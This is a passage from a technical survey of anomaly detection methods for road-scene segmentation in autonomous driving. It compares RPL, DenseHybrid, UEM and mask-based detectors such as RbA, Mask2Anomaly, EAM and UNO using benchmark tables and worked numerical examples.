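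The two-point loss affects every frame, but the car benefits only when something unfamiliar is in view. If that happens in one frame out of 10,000, the network labels the other 9,999 a little less accurately with no benefit. Because mIoU is an average over 19 classes, a two-point loss could mean that one class lost 38 points and the others lost none. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, warn that retraining can make the network mislabel less common classes, such as fence and pavement, as road. Several of them had worked on PEBAL, and they measured a loss of 1.27 points for it on the Cityscapes test images, more than its original paper reported.

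A car could keep the original network for its labels and run a retrained copy for the anomaly map, but that would roughly double the computation. Adding a module that reuses features the segmentation network has already computed takes less. Liu and colleagues call their module RPL, for residual pattern learning. Nayal, Shoeb and Güney (2024), in *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects*, call theirs UEM, for unknown estimation module. *DenseHybrid* (Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić, 2022) also adds a small outlier head, but retrains the rest of the network along with it.

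| | Left untouched | Tuned on pasted outliers | Outlier source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPL | The whole segmentation network | A side block with 30.9 million parameters | COCO |
| DenseHybrid | Nothing | The whole network and a small extra head | ADE20K |
| UEM | The whole segmentation network | A module with 788,000 parameters | COCO |

### RPL: correcting the features of a frozen network

Liu and colleagues start from DeepLabv3+, which works in three stages. A backbone turns the image into features $f$, a block $a$ combines the features at each location with those of its surroundings, and a head $h$ turns the result into 19 logits. RPL adds a second block, $r$, with nearly the same structure as $a$. It reads the same backbone features and computes a correction, which is added just before the head:

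$$\tilde z = h\big(a(f)\big), \qquad \hat z = h\big(a(f) + r(f)\big)$$

The label map comes from $\tilde z$, so it is identical to the original network's. The anomaly score is the free energy of $\hat z$. Each frame therefore needs the extra block and a second pass through the head.

Only the side block learns. On street pixels, its loss rewards $\hat z$ for reproducing the label that the frozen network chose, and for having the same entropy as $\tilde z$. On pasted pixels, the loss is

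$$\max(0,\,-E),$$

with a weight of 0.05. The crate with a free energy of −8.07 would add 8.07 before weighting, and training would keep pushing until its energy reached zero. With 19 equal logits, that happens when each is about −2.94. PEBAL's outlier loss stops at −6 and comes with a second margin for street pixels. Liu and colleagues drop both margins, partly because they are hard to tune and partly because street pixels vastly outnumber pasted ones and dominate the training.

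The street loss trains the side block to copy the frozen network, including its uncertainty. If the frozen network classifies a dark hedge with low confidence, the side block learns to do the same. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

They add another loss to deal with unfamiliar surroundings. A detector that has seen outliers only in Cityscapes may flag an ordinary country lane because the whole scene looks foreign. During training, an extra layer turns each sampled pixel into a vector, and a contrastive loss pulls inlier vectors towards other inliers, outlier vectors towards other outliers, and the two groups apart. For a pixel vector $u$, a vector $v$ of the same kind and vectors $n$ of the other kind, the loss is

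$$-\log \frac{e^{u\cdot v/\tau}}{e^{u\cdot v/\tau} + \sum_n e^{u\cdot n/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.1.$$

The vectors $u$ come from street scenes with pasted objects. They are compared with vectors from both those scenes and complete COCO images, where the background counts as inlier. The vectors for a sheep pasted into Cityscapes should then be similar to those for a sheep in a COCO field, and the vectors for the field should be similar to those for the street.

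Liu and colleagues tested the parts on public images:

| Training of the side block | Fishyscapes Lost and Found AP | FPR95 | Road Anomaly AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy maximisation | 52.10% | 5.04% | 49.22% | 28.63% |
| Two margin losses | 51.47% | 6.64% | 52.66% | 34.39% |
| RPL's outlier loss | 56.85% | 4.52% | 57.28% | 31.96% |
| With entropy matching | 63.72% | 3.79% | 63.02% | 30.66% |
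| With the contrastive loss as well | 70.61% | 2.52% | 71.61% | 17.74% |
| RPL's outlier loss, block used as a separate classifier | 32.57% | 17.18% | 57.99% | 33.72% |

The contrastive loss cut FPR95 on Road Anomaly by over 40%, which fits its purpose, since that dataset's photographs come from many kinds of places. AP was 67.37% on Lost and Found and 62.61% on Road Anomaly when all the sampled pixels came from street scenes, compared with 56.84% and 69.89% when they all came from COCO images. Using street scenes for $u$ and both sources for the comparison gave the best result on both datasets.

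In the last row, the side block classifies pixels by itself instead of correcting the frozen network's features. Compared with the third row, which uses the same outlier loss, AP is 24 points lower on the small obstacles of Lost and Found but almost the same on Road Anomaly. The frozen head apparently helps mainly with small objects.

The side block also helps with other losses. On the 30 public images of RoadObstacle21, adding the RPL block to PEBAL raised its AP from about 10% to 84.23%. This suggests that PEBAL's poor result there came less from its loss than from the part of the network it tuned, although 30 images is a small test set.

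Even with a frozen label map, the detector can raise false alarms. Liu and colleagues counted them on Cityscapes validation images, flagging every pixel with a free energy above zero. Without the contrastive loss, the detector wrongly flagged an average of 4,361 pixels out of about 1.8 million per image. Tripling the weight of the outlier loss raised that to 19,837, while adding the contrastive loss at the original weight lowered it to 1,949. The block learns what to flag entirely from COCO objects, so making it more responsive to them also makes it flag more pixels in ordinary streets.

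### DenseHybrid: an outlier head combined with free energy

Grcić and colleagues combine the signal from an outlier head with that from a model of normal data, and the two fail in different ways. The outlier head can miss objects unlike the outliers it was trained on. The model of normal data can in principle be trained without outliers, but it sometimes assigns higher likelihood to foreign inputs than to normal ones.

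The head is a single small layer that reads the features just before the classifier and computes the probability $o$ that a pixel is an outlier. The likelihood comes from the known-class logits. Grcić and colleagues treat the sum $\hat p(x) = \sum_c e^{z_c}$ as proportional to the probability of the input, the same reading that motivates free energy as a score. Turning it into a true probability would require dividing by a constant $Z$, a total over every possible image, which nobody can compute. But $Z$ is the same for every pixel and does not affect their ranking, so Grcić and colleagues leave it out:

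$$s = \ln o - \ln \hat p(x) = \ln o + E$$

The score is therefore the free energy plus the log of the head's output. If the crate has a free energy of −8.07 and the head gives it a probability of 0.9, its score is −8.07 − 0.11 = −8.18. A pixel on the border between a building and the sky might have a higher free energy, −7, and look more anomalous on that measure alone. But if the head gives it a probability of only 0.01, its score is −7 − 4.61 = −11.61, well below the crate's.

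Training uses ordinary cross-entropy and $-\ln(1-o)$ on street pixels. The loss on a pasted pixel is

$$\beta\,\big(-\ln o + \ln \hat p(x)\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the influence of the outliers. The first part raises the head's output and the second raises the free energy. Unlike the outlier losses in PEBAL and RPL, the second part has no point at which it stops, so it rewards lower logits on pasted objects without limit. Grcić and colleagues include no matching loss to keep free energy low on street pixels, arguing that cross-entropy already raises the correct logit. But cross-entropy doesn't fix the overall level of the logits. In practice, the fine-tuning lasts only 10 epochs in the main photographic experiments, which limits how far the logits can drift.

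| Score | Fishyscapes Lost and Found AP | FPR95 | Fishyscapes Static AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier head only | 42.9 ± 4.2% | 42.1% | 47.8 ± 5.0% | 41.6% |
| Free energy only | 60.5 ± 2.6% | 7.4% | 54.2 ± 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Both | 63.8 ± 2.9% | 6.1% | 60.0 ± 2.0% | 4.9% |

Free energy accounts for most of the detection performance. On real obstacles, the head adds about three points of AP, not much more than the variation over the last three training epochs. The gain is clearer on the pasted objects of Static, as expected, since the head learned from pasted objects. Free energy also depends on pasted objects here, because the outlier loss has shaped the logits from which it is computed.

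The module adds little computation. On an NVIDIA RTX 3090, DenseHybrid raised a segmentation network's processing time for a two-megapixel image from 60.9 to 63.7 milliseconds. But retraining reduced segmentation accuracy, lowering mIoU on the simulated streets of StreetHazards from 65.0% to 63.0%.

Grcić and colleagues argue that false alarms reduce segmentation accuracy far more than retraining does, and that ordinary mIoU doesn't count them. They set the anomaly threshold to catch 95% of outlier pixels, relabel every flagged pixel as "outlier", and recompute mIoU for the known classes, so a road pixel flagged by mistake counts as an error. By this measure, the unmodified network with the largest logit as its anomaly score fell from 65.0% to 41.2%, and DenseHybrid fell from 63.0% to 45.8%. A detector that loses two points of ordinary mIoU can therefore still label the scene better overall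 if it raises fewer false alarms.

RPL avoids that trade-off. When Liu and colleagues ran it on the same data, its ordinary mIoU stayed at 65.0%. With outliers included, its mIoU was 58.1% in one simulated town and 54.4% in the other, compared with 46.1% and 45.3% for DenseHybrid. These losses would be smaller in a system whose threshold was set to catch a smaller share of the outliers.

### Why compare two likelihoods

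A low likelihood does not by itself mean that a pixel is an outlier. Shoeb and colleagues point out that normal data has rare examples of its own, and a density model can assign these a low likelihood too. Bicycles, for instance, cover far fewer pixels in Cityscapes than road does. A likelihood ratio asks instead how much more probable a pixel's features would be among outliers than among known classes:

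$$\text{LR}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

Suppose a detector has estimated both densities for four pixels:

| Pixel | $p_{\text{in}}$ | $p_{\text{out}}$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tarmac | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Unusual bicycle | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| Crate that resembles pasted objects | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 50 |
| Debris that resembles nothing in training | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |

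Under the inlier model, the bicycle is a thousand times less likely than tarmac and also less likely than the crate, so any threshold on $p_{\text{in}}$ that flags the crate also flags the bicycle. The ratio separates them because the bicycle is ten times more likely as an inlier than as an outlier. With a threshold of 1 on the ratio, the detector flags only the crate.

The method misses the debris, which is as unlikely as the bicycle under both models and so gets the same ratio. If $p_{\text{out}}$ described all real outliers, the Neyman–Pearson lemma would guarantee that no other test could catch more of them at the same false alarm rate. But the available $p_{\text{out}}$ describes pasted objects, so the guarantee covers only those.

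A detector can derive the likelihood ratio from a binary classifier instead of estimating the two densities separately, as Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) do in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*. If inliers and outliers are equally common in training and a well-trained classifier gives a pixel the outlier probability $o$, the likelihood ratio is $o/(1-o)$. The crate would get an $o$ of 98%, since 0.01 is 98% of 0.0102. Unequal proportions only multiply every ratio by the same constant, so adjusting the threshold can compensate for them. By this argument, a separate outlier head like the one Bevandić and colleagues used in 2019 already estimates a likelihood ratio.

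### UEM: a small module on frozen DINOv2 features

Nayal and colleagues train in two stages. They first keep DINOv2 frozen and train a decoder and classifier on Cityscapes in the usual way. Then they freeze the decoder and classifier too, paste COCO objects into the street scenes with a modified AnomalyMix, and train only UEM. Each pixel's DINOv2 features pass through three small layers to a head with two outputs, $\tilde p_{\text{out}}$ for outliers and $\tilde p_{\text{in}}$ for inliers of any class. The score also uses the largest known-class logit from the frozen segmentation network:

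$$\text{LLR} = \log \tilde p_{\text{out}} - \log \tilde p_{\text{in}} - \max_c z_c$$

The loss is binary cross-entropy on this combined score, with pasted pixels as one class and street pixels as the other. UEM therefore learns to complement the segmentation network, and it has less to correct where the largest logit is already low on a pasted object.

The formula's derivation has two weak steps. Nayal and colleagues multiply the two sources of inlier confidence on the grounds that they are independent, but both depend on the same DINOv2 features. In the version with an ordinary classifier, they also replace the log of the largest class probability with the largest logit, because normalisation does not change which class scores highest. But normalisation does change how pixels compare with each other, as with the two versions of the crate, which had the same top probability but different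 largest logits. The substitution probably helps, but the result is no longer strictly a likelihood ratio.

Nayal and colleagues also tested versions that model the densities explicitly, as mixtures of Gaussian distributions. Averaged over four test sets, using such mixtures for both the known classes and UEM gave an AP of 86.87% and an FPR95 of 4.92%, compared with 88.44% and 3.86% for ordinary classifiers in both places. In their comparison of scores, the known classes have mixtures and UEM has an ordinary classifier:

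| Backbone | Score | Road Anomaly AP | FPR95 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | Inlier likelihood | 32.34% | 56.53% | 5.51% | 69.16% |
| Swin | UEM's outlier output | 61.48% | 32.34% | 38.30% | 18.10% |
| Swin | Ratio | 65.42% | 27.96% | 43.53% | 18.88% |
| DINOv2 | Inlier likelihood | 64.77% | 28.25% | 15.00% | 40.70% |
| DINOv2 | UEM's outlier output | 88.54% | 13.55% | 63.53% | 3.76% |
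| DINOv2 | Ratio | 92.86% | 8.95% | 79.02% | 1.62% |

With DINOv2, the ratio beats both of the other scores, by a wide margin on the small obstacles. Most of its improvement over the inlier likelihood comes from the outlier output, which UEM trains on pasted COCO objects. The backbone matters about as much as the outlier output. On Road Anomaly, the full ratio with Swin, which was trained on labelled images, only just beats the inlier likelihood with DINOv2, which uses no outlier training.

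Nayal and colleagues trained their DINOv2 network with PEBAL's scoring function to separate the backbone's contribution from the method's. Its AP on Road Anomaly was 92.98%, level with UEM and more than double the original PEBAL's 45.10%. On Lost and Found, its AP was only 51.11%, against UEM's 79.02%. The likelihood ratio therefore seems to matter mainly for small obstacles, while DINOv2 explains the result on larger and more varied objects. UEM also leaves the known-class labels intact, whereas Nayal and colleagues found that fine-tuning with the older methods damaged them even more on DINOv2 than on other backbones.

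UEM adds less than 1% to a network of 101 million parameters, so it needs little extra computation, but a car would still have to run DINOv2 on every frame.

### When the pasted outliers are a poor guide

A binary classifier can be very confident about features far from anything in its training data. Hölle and colleagues found this with a small classifier on frozen DINOv2 features, trained on pasted COCO objects. They replaced its single probability with two amounts of evidence, $e_{\text{out}}$ and $e_{\text{in}}$, and used the score

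$$\frac{e_{\text{out}} + 1}{e_{\text{in}} + 1}.$$

A familiar road pixel might have 500 units of inlier evidence and no outlier evidence, for a ratio of about 0.002. A pixel unlike anything in training should have little evidence of either kind, for a ratio near 1, so it would rank well above the road but below an object with strong outlier evidence. An extra loss discourages the network from producing evidence for the wrong answer.

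| Test set | Plain classifier: AP | FPR95 | With evidence: AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found NoKnown | 73.67% | 6.63% | 80.90% | 1.20% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 86.58% | 0.53% | 91.07% | 0.19% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 92.64% | 7.74% | 94.19% | 5.82% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 92.92% | 1.23% | 95.44% | 0.49% |

The largest gain is on Lost and Found, whose boxes and pallets, as Hölle and colleagues point out, differ substantially from the COCO objects used in training. This supports their view that overconfidence about pasted outliers causes errors on real ones. But the module also learns its evidence from pasted objects, so real debris may still produce strong evidence for "road" instead of the cautious ratio near 1.

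*Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (2024) also extends the ratio, applying it to whole segments. It uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general network that outlines objects around given points, and compares each segment with stored examples of free road and of obstacles. Estimating the densities from the nearest examples worked better than fitting Gaussian mixtures or neural density models. But SAM receives its points on a regular grid, and a small object between them may not get its own segment. On Lost and Found NoKnown, Shoeb and colleagues list a mean F1 of 72.6% for this method, against 46.5% for UEM, but an FPR95 of 100%. Presumably more than 5% of the outlier pixels lie in objects that SAM failed to separate from the road, so the detector can catch 95% of outlier pixels only by flagging everything.

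## Training networks that predict whole regions

Most detectors described so far score each pixel separately, so they can flag one half of a crate and miss the other. Since 2022 several groups have instead built detectors on mask networks, which predict whole regions and assign a class to each. RbA, Mask2Anomaly, EAM and UNO all fine-tune a mask network called Mask2Former on pasted objects. In March 2025 they held four of the top five places for AP on RoadObstacle21 in the survey by Shoeb and colleagues.

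### From regions to pixel scores

Cheng, Misra and colleagues introduced Mask2Former in *Masked-attention Mask Transformer for Universal Image Segmentation* (2021). The network computes a fixed number of vectors called object queries, usually 100, and each query produces one region. For query $i$, the network outputs a mask $m_i$, which gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly it belongs to the region. It also outputs class probabilities $p_i$ for the region, covering the known classes and an extra "no object" class for queries that have nothing to describe in the image. The score of class $c$ at a pixel adds up the contributions of all regions:

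$$q_c = \sum_i m_i\, p_i(c)$$

Suppose there are only two known classes, road and car, and three regions:

| Region | Road | Car | No object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Three pixels then get these scores:

| Pixel | Mask values of regions 1, 2 and 3 | Road score | Car score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tarmac | 0.97, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
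| Border between car and road | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Crate | 0.05, 0.04, 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The label map still shows the crate as road, because road has the highest score. But a pixel's scores don't have to add up to one, so they can all be low when no region covers the pixel. Rescaling them with softmax would hide the low scores that indicate a possible anomaly.

Mask2Former's training encourages this behaviour by pairing each labelled region with the query that fits it best, then training that query's mask to cover the region and nothing else. In *RbA*, Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues found that a single query makes most of the confident predictions for each class. When they removed all the other queries, accuracy barely changed for most classes, although it dropped for rare ones such as trains and buses. Each of these queries therefore works much like a yes-or-no detector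 for its class.

*Maskomaly* (2023) applies the idea directly, treating a pixel as an outlier if it lies outside every region of a known class. But some outliers lie inside one of these regions. Grcić and colleagues, who developed EAM, looked at the largest mask value of each pixel in the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images. Nearly all inlier pixels had a high value, while outlier pixels split into a low group and a high group. Using this value alone as the anomaly score gave an AP of only 30.9%. Obstacles in the high group lie inside regions that the network predicted for something else, such as the road. Training on pasted objects can teach the network to leave such obstacles out of its regions.

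### RbA: low scores for every known class

RbA stands for "rejected by all". Its anomaly score is

$$\text{RbA} = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} \tanh(q_c),$$

where $\tanh$ compresses high scores more than low ones. The table compares it with the negative of the largest class score, and with EAM's score, which is explained below.

| Pixel | Largest class score, negated | RbA | EAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tarmac | −0.95 | −0.76 | −0.96 |
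| Border between car and road | −0.50 | −0.88 | −0.93 |
| Crate | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.09 |

With the largest-score measure, the border's anomaly score is about halfway between those of tarmac and the crate. RbA adds the border's two medium class scores, so the border looks even less anomalous than clean tarmac. The sum also helps in dark or blurred areas, where several classes may have weak scores. If eight classes scored 0.12 each, the largest-score measure would give −0.12, close to the crate's score, but RbA would give about −0.96.

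For fine-tuning, RbA adds a loss on the pasted pixels to Mask2Former's usual training:

$$\max(0,\; \alpha - \text{RbA})^2, \qquad \alpha = 5$$

RbA can never exceed zero, so a pasted pixel never reaches the target of 5, and the loss keeps pushing its known-class scores down, however low they already are. With $\alpha = 0$, the push would fade as the scores approached zero. The difference is small in practice. On Road Anomaly, AP was 84.3% with $\alpha = 0$ and between 85.2% and 85.6% with values of $\alpha$ from 2 to 10.

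Which part of the network to tune matters more. RbA tunes only the last layers that produce the masks and classes, which hold 0.21% of all parameters. Tuning the whole network instead lowered mIoU from 82.2% to 80.8%. It raised AP on the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images from 70.8% to 73.9%, but lowered it on Road Anomaly from 85.4% to 76.0%, perhaps because a fully tuned network adapts more closely to Cityscapes streets, which resemble Lost and Found much more than they resemble the web photographs in Road Anomaly.

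### Mask2Anomaly: attention, a margin and a filter

Rai, Cermelli and colleagues describe Mask2Anomaly in *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation*. Its anomaly score is $A = 1 - \max_c q_c$, which would be 0.05 for the tarmac and 0.95 for the crate. They found this score worked badly on an ordinary Mask2Former with a small backbone, so they changed the network, the training and the final score map.

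Mask2Former refines its queries over several layers, and in each layer masked attention limits a query to image features inside the region it has predicted so far. This helps with known classes but can cause a query to miss an unfamiliar object in the background. Mask2Anomaly adds a second attention term for features outside the region. On the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, this change alone raised AP from 10.6% to 32.4% and lowered FPR95 from 89% to 26%, before any training on outliers.

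The mask contrastive loss then uses COCO objects pasted into Cityscapes. At each pixel it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}A^2 \;\text{ for street pixels}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\; 0.75 - A)^2 \;\text{ for pasted pixels}.$$

The published formula has $A - 1$ in place of $A$, which would also reward low class scores on ordinary street, so the version given here is presumably the intended one. A pasted crate inside the road region might have an $A$ of 0.07 and add 0.23 to the loss. Once its $A$ passes 0.75, it adds nothing. Unlike RbA's extra loss, this one also acts on street pixels. The border pixel, with an $A$ of 0.50, adds 0.125, which encourages the network to cover it fully with one region.

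Rai and colleagues compared this loss with binary cross-entropy on the same images:

| Loss on pasted objects | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 63.23% | 71.59% |
| Mask contrastive loss | 69.41% | 9.46% |

FPR95 differs much more than AP. As with the SAM-based detector, this can happen when slightly more than 5% of the obstacle pixels score no higher than ordinary road. AP drops by only a few points because the other obstacle pixels still rank near the top.

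Cross-entropy probably doesn't always perform this badly. The published formula takes the log of a negative number, so it isn't clear what Rai and colleagues ran. In a similar comparison on the same images in *RbA*, replacing cross-entropy with RbA's loss raised AP from 64.9% to 70.8% but lowered FPR95 only from 6.9% to 6.3%. Both experiments show an advantage of about six points of AP for the margin-style losses, but only Rai and colleagues' experiment shows a large reduction in false alarms.

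Mask2Anomaly's last step is a refinement mask. Segmentation researchers distinguish countable "things", such as cars, from "stuff", such as vegetation, buildings and sky. The mask sets the anomaly score to zero at every pixel in a "stuff" region, except on the road. With the contrastive loss in place, this lowered FPR95 from 24.1% to 9.5% and barely changed AP.

Without the contrastive loss, the refinement made detection worse, raising FPR95 from 26% with the new attention alone to 87%. Presumably many obstacles were still inside "stuff" regions, so the filter erased them. The same could happen in use to a crate on the pavement or a sheep in front of a hedge if the network groups it with the pavement or hedge. Rai and colleagues also show cases where Mask2Anomaly misses tiny obstacles and flags potholes.

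### EAM: uncertainty about regions

EAM computes uncertainty for each region first and only then passes it to the pixels:

$$\text{EAM} = \sum_i m_i \big(-\max_c p_i(c)\big)$$

At the border between car and road, the network classifies region 1 as road and region 2 as car, both with high confidence. Only the position of the boundary between them is uncertain. Taking the largest class score at the pixel confuses uncertainty about the boundary with uncertainty about the class, and gives −0.50. EAM adds the confidence of both regions and gives −0.93, close to the tarmac's −0.96.

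Before any outlier training, this reduced FPR95 on the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images from 28.0%, the result with the largest class score from the same network, to 20.5%. AP hardly changed (52.0% vs. 51.2%). Using only the strongest region at each pixel and ignoring how strongly it covers the pixel gave an AP of 3.5%.

EAM needs no new loss to train on pasted objects. Grcić and colleagues cut objects out of ADE20K, paste them into street scenes and label them void, meaning they belong to no region. Mask2Former's ordinary loss already trains each mask to be 1 inside its labelled region and 0 elsewhere, so a road mask that includes a pasted sofa increases the loss, and the network learns to exclude the sofa. The same label would have no effect in a network that classifies each pixel separately, because the usual cross-entropy loss skips void pixels.

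### UNO: a class for outlier regions

During training, EAM learns which pixels to leave out of its regions. Delić and colleagues train their detector, UNO, to draw regions around outliers as well. They add an outlier class to the known classes and "no object". They keep it separate from "no object", the label for unused queries, because unused queries are normal in any street scene and shouldn't count as evidence of an anomaly.

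The probability of the outlier class is called negative objectness, because it shows how much a region resembles the negative examples, the pasted objects. UNO combines it with uncertainty about the known classes:

$$\text{UNO} = \sum_i m_i \big(p_i(\text{outlier}) - \max_c p_i(c)\big)$$

Suppose a fourth region covers the crate with a mask value of 0.9 and has a probability of 0.85 for the outlier class and 0.05 for road. It adds 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.72 to the crate's score. The other regions contribute about −0.09, so the total is 0.63, whereas EAM's score can never exceed zero. If the crate resembles nothing in the training data and no region covers it, its score stays near −0.09, which is still far above the tarmac's −0.96.

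Delić and colleagues tested the two parts separately:

| Score | Fishyscapes Lost and Found AP | FPR95 | Road Anomaly AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 74.1% | 4.5% | 66.2% | 8.0% |
| Negative objectness only | 69.0% | 1.6% | 80.4% | 19.8% |
| Both | 81.8% | 1.3% | 88.5% | 7.4% |

Combining uncertainty with negative objectness gives the best result in every column. Uncertainty alone causes false alarms at borders between classes, and negative objectness alone flags some ordinary objects, but their errors rarely overlap.

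EAM is a good comparison for UNO because both use a large Swin-L backbone, train on Cityscapes and Vistas, and paste ADE20K objects. On the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, EAM's AP of 81.5% was almost the same as UNO's, but its FPR95 of 4.2% was higher. On Road Anomaly, EAM had an AP of only 69.4%. UNO's separate outlier class therefore seems to help most with the larger and more varied objects in Road Anomaly.

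### The best pixel score and the best object score

Shoeb and colleagues list these results on RoadObstacle21:

| Detector | AP | FPR95 | Mean sIoU | Mean PPV | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 95.12% | 0.08% | 53.34% | 59.08% | 57.44% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 93.22% | 0.20% | 55.72% | 75.42% | 68.15% |
| UNO | 93.19% | 0.16% | 70.97% | 72.17% | 77.65% |
| EAM | 92.87% | 0.52% | 65.85% | 76.50% | 75.58% |

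RbA has the best AP and FPR95 but the lowest mean F1, 20 points below UNO's. One possible reason is that pixel measures such as AP and FPR95 give more weight to large obstacles. Suppose a test set has one obstacle of 10,000 pixels and nine of 100 pixels, and two detectors that never flag road. Detector A flags all of the large obstacle and none of the small ones, so it finds 92% of the obstacle pixels but misses nine of the ten obstacles. Detector B flags 80% of every obstacle, so it finds fewer of the pixels but misses no obstacle entirely.

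| | Outlier pixels caught | Obstacles found | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 10,000 of 10,900 (92%) | 1 of 10 | 18% |
| Detector B | 8,720 of 10,900 (80%) | 10 of 10 | 100% |

If the remaining outlier pixels score no higher than the road, the pixel-level AP is about 92% for detector A and 80% for detector B, although B does better on objects.

RbA's low sIoU suggests that it often outlines obstacles poorly. *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* shows examples, including a damaged tyre, where RbA flags only part of the object. The missing parts lower sIoU, though splitting the prediction for an obstacle into pieces would not.

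RbA's PPV is also low, so many of the areas it flags contain a good deal of ordinary road. This can happen even with an FPR95 of 0.08%. If the scored road fills between 15% and 39% of a two-megapixel frame, as in the two obstacle sets described earlier, 0.08% of it is about 260 to 660 pixels. That is enough for five to twelve false detections just above the benchmark's 50-pixel limit, in frames that average little more than one obstacle.

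Mean F1 also depends on a single threshold, the one that gives the best pixel-level F1. That threshold may suit large obstacles but be too strict or too loose for small ones. Shoeb and colleagues point out that a detector whose useful scores lie in a narrow range is especially sensitive to the choice of threshold.

RbA's lead in AP is less certain than the table suggests. The 2022 version of *RbA* reports an AP of 91.8% and a mean F1 of 60.9% on the same test, which would put it last of the four on AP too. It also describes a Swin-B backbone, while Shoeb and colleagues say that RbA used the larger Swin-L, so the results may come from different models. If so, the newer model scored three points higher on AP and three points lower on mean F1.

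The other three APs are within 0.4 points of each other, too close to rank. When Rai and colleagues trained Mask2Anomaly separately on two random sets of 300 COCO images, its AP on the public RoadObstacle21 images differed by 0.6 points. DenseHybrid's differed by almost 13 points. The gaps in mean F1 are much larger and are a better guide to which detector finds more obstacles.

Predicting regions seems to help detect whole objects. UEM, which scores individual pixels from DINOv2 features, has an AP of 94.38% in the same survey but a mean F1 of only 43.30%. The likelihood-ratio detector based on SAM segments, which also makes decisions about whole regions, has the highest mean F1, at 78.40%.

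### Network, backbone or outliers?

Comparing these detectors with older ones such as PEBAL mixes several changes, because the newer ones usually have a different type of network, a stronger backbone and different outlier training. Grcić and colleagues separated the first two by training networks on Cityscapes without any outliers. AP on the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images was:

| Network | ResNet-50 backbone | Swin-L backbone |
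|---|---|---|
| Classifies each pixel | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| Mask2Former with EAM's score | 20.8% | 52.0% |

The larger backbone helped only the mask network. Both types of network segmented the known classes about equally well with the same backbone, so the improvement isn't due to better labelling of ordinary streets. The contrast is less extreme on Road Anomaly, where the Swin-L networks had APs of 49.3% and 66.7%.

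Using a mask network does not guarantee good results, however. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* reports a mean F1 of 4.8% on RoadObstacle21 for an unmodified Mask2Former with a ResNet-50 backbone, compared with 69.8% for Mask2Anomaly with a backbone of the same size. Mask2Anomaly's new attention, outlier training and refinement must account for most of that difference.

In *RbA*, Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues also tried older outlier training on Mask2Former, using the same Swin-B backbone throughout:

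| Training and score | mIoU | Road Anomaly AP | Fishyscapes Lost and Found AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, largest class score | 82.25% | 77.31% | 58.52% |
| PEBAL | 75.32% | 79.01% | 62.67% |
| DenseHybrid | 80.27% | 78.57% | 36.94% |
| RbA | 82.20% | 85.42% | 70.81% |

Switching PEBAL from its original network to Mask2Former raised its AP on Road Anomaly by 34 points, from 45.10%. The same Mask2Former reached 77.31% without training on outliers, so PEBAL's training added less than two points, and it lowered mIoU by seven points. PEBAL's losses suit networks that classify pixels, and they may need more adjustment for a network whose class scores come from regions.

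The benefit of outlier training also depends on the backbone. With RbA, it raised AP on Road Anomaly by 30 points for the weakest backbone tested, a convolutional network, and by 7 points for Swin-B, the strongest. A strong backbone seems to provide some of what a weaker one has to learn from pasted objects. The weakest backbone still reached only 52.0% AP after outlier training, below the 78.5% that Swin-B reached without it.

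EAM's gain from outliers is harder to isolate. Its AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found rose from 52.0% to 81.5% with pasted ADE20K objects, but the version trained on outliers was also trained on the more varied street scenes of Vistas. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognizing ordinary streets better.

Large backbones take a lot of computation to run in a car. Shoeb and colleagues consider Swin-L, with about 200 million parameters, impractical for real-time use. They also say these methods don't transfer easily to other networks because they rely on how Mask2Former's queries behave. Mask2Anomaly, with a much smaller backbone, comes close to UNO on RoadObstacle21, although its mean F1 is about nine points lower.

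Work published in 2025 mostly adds large pretrained models to these detectors. *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road* (2025) builds on Mask2Anomaly and adds MaskCLIP, which uses a model trained on images and text to label parts of an image. *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* passes RbA's score map to SAM to complete objects that RbA flags only in part. It also uses the predicted road area to suppress alarms about things that don't affect the car's path.

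## Making inserted objects fit the scene

Any detector trained on pasted objects may learn to recognise traces of pasting instead of unfamiliar objects. These traces include hard edges, texture that doesn't match the scene, and sizes that don't fit an object's distance.

### Unfamiliar or merely pasted

Imagine two networks, one that has learned to detect pasting and one that has learned to detect unfamiliar objects:

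| Pixels | Detects pasting | Detects unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary street | Normal | Normal |
| Pasted sofa | Outlier | Outlier |
| Pasted car | Outlier | Normal |
| Real crate | Normal | Outlier |

Training usually covers only the top two rows, where both networks give the same answers. Pasted cars and real crates tell them apart.

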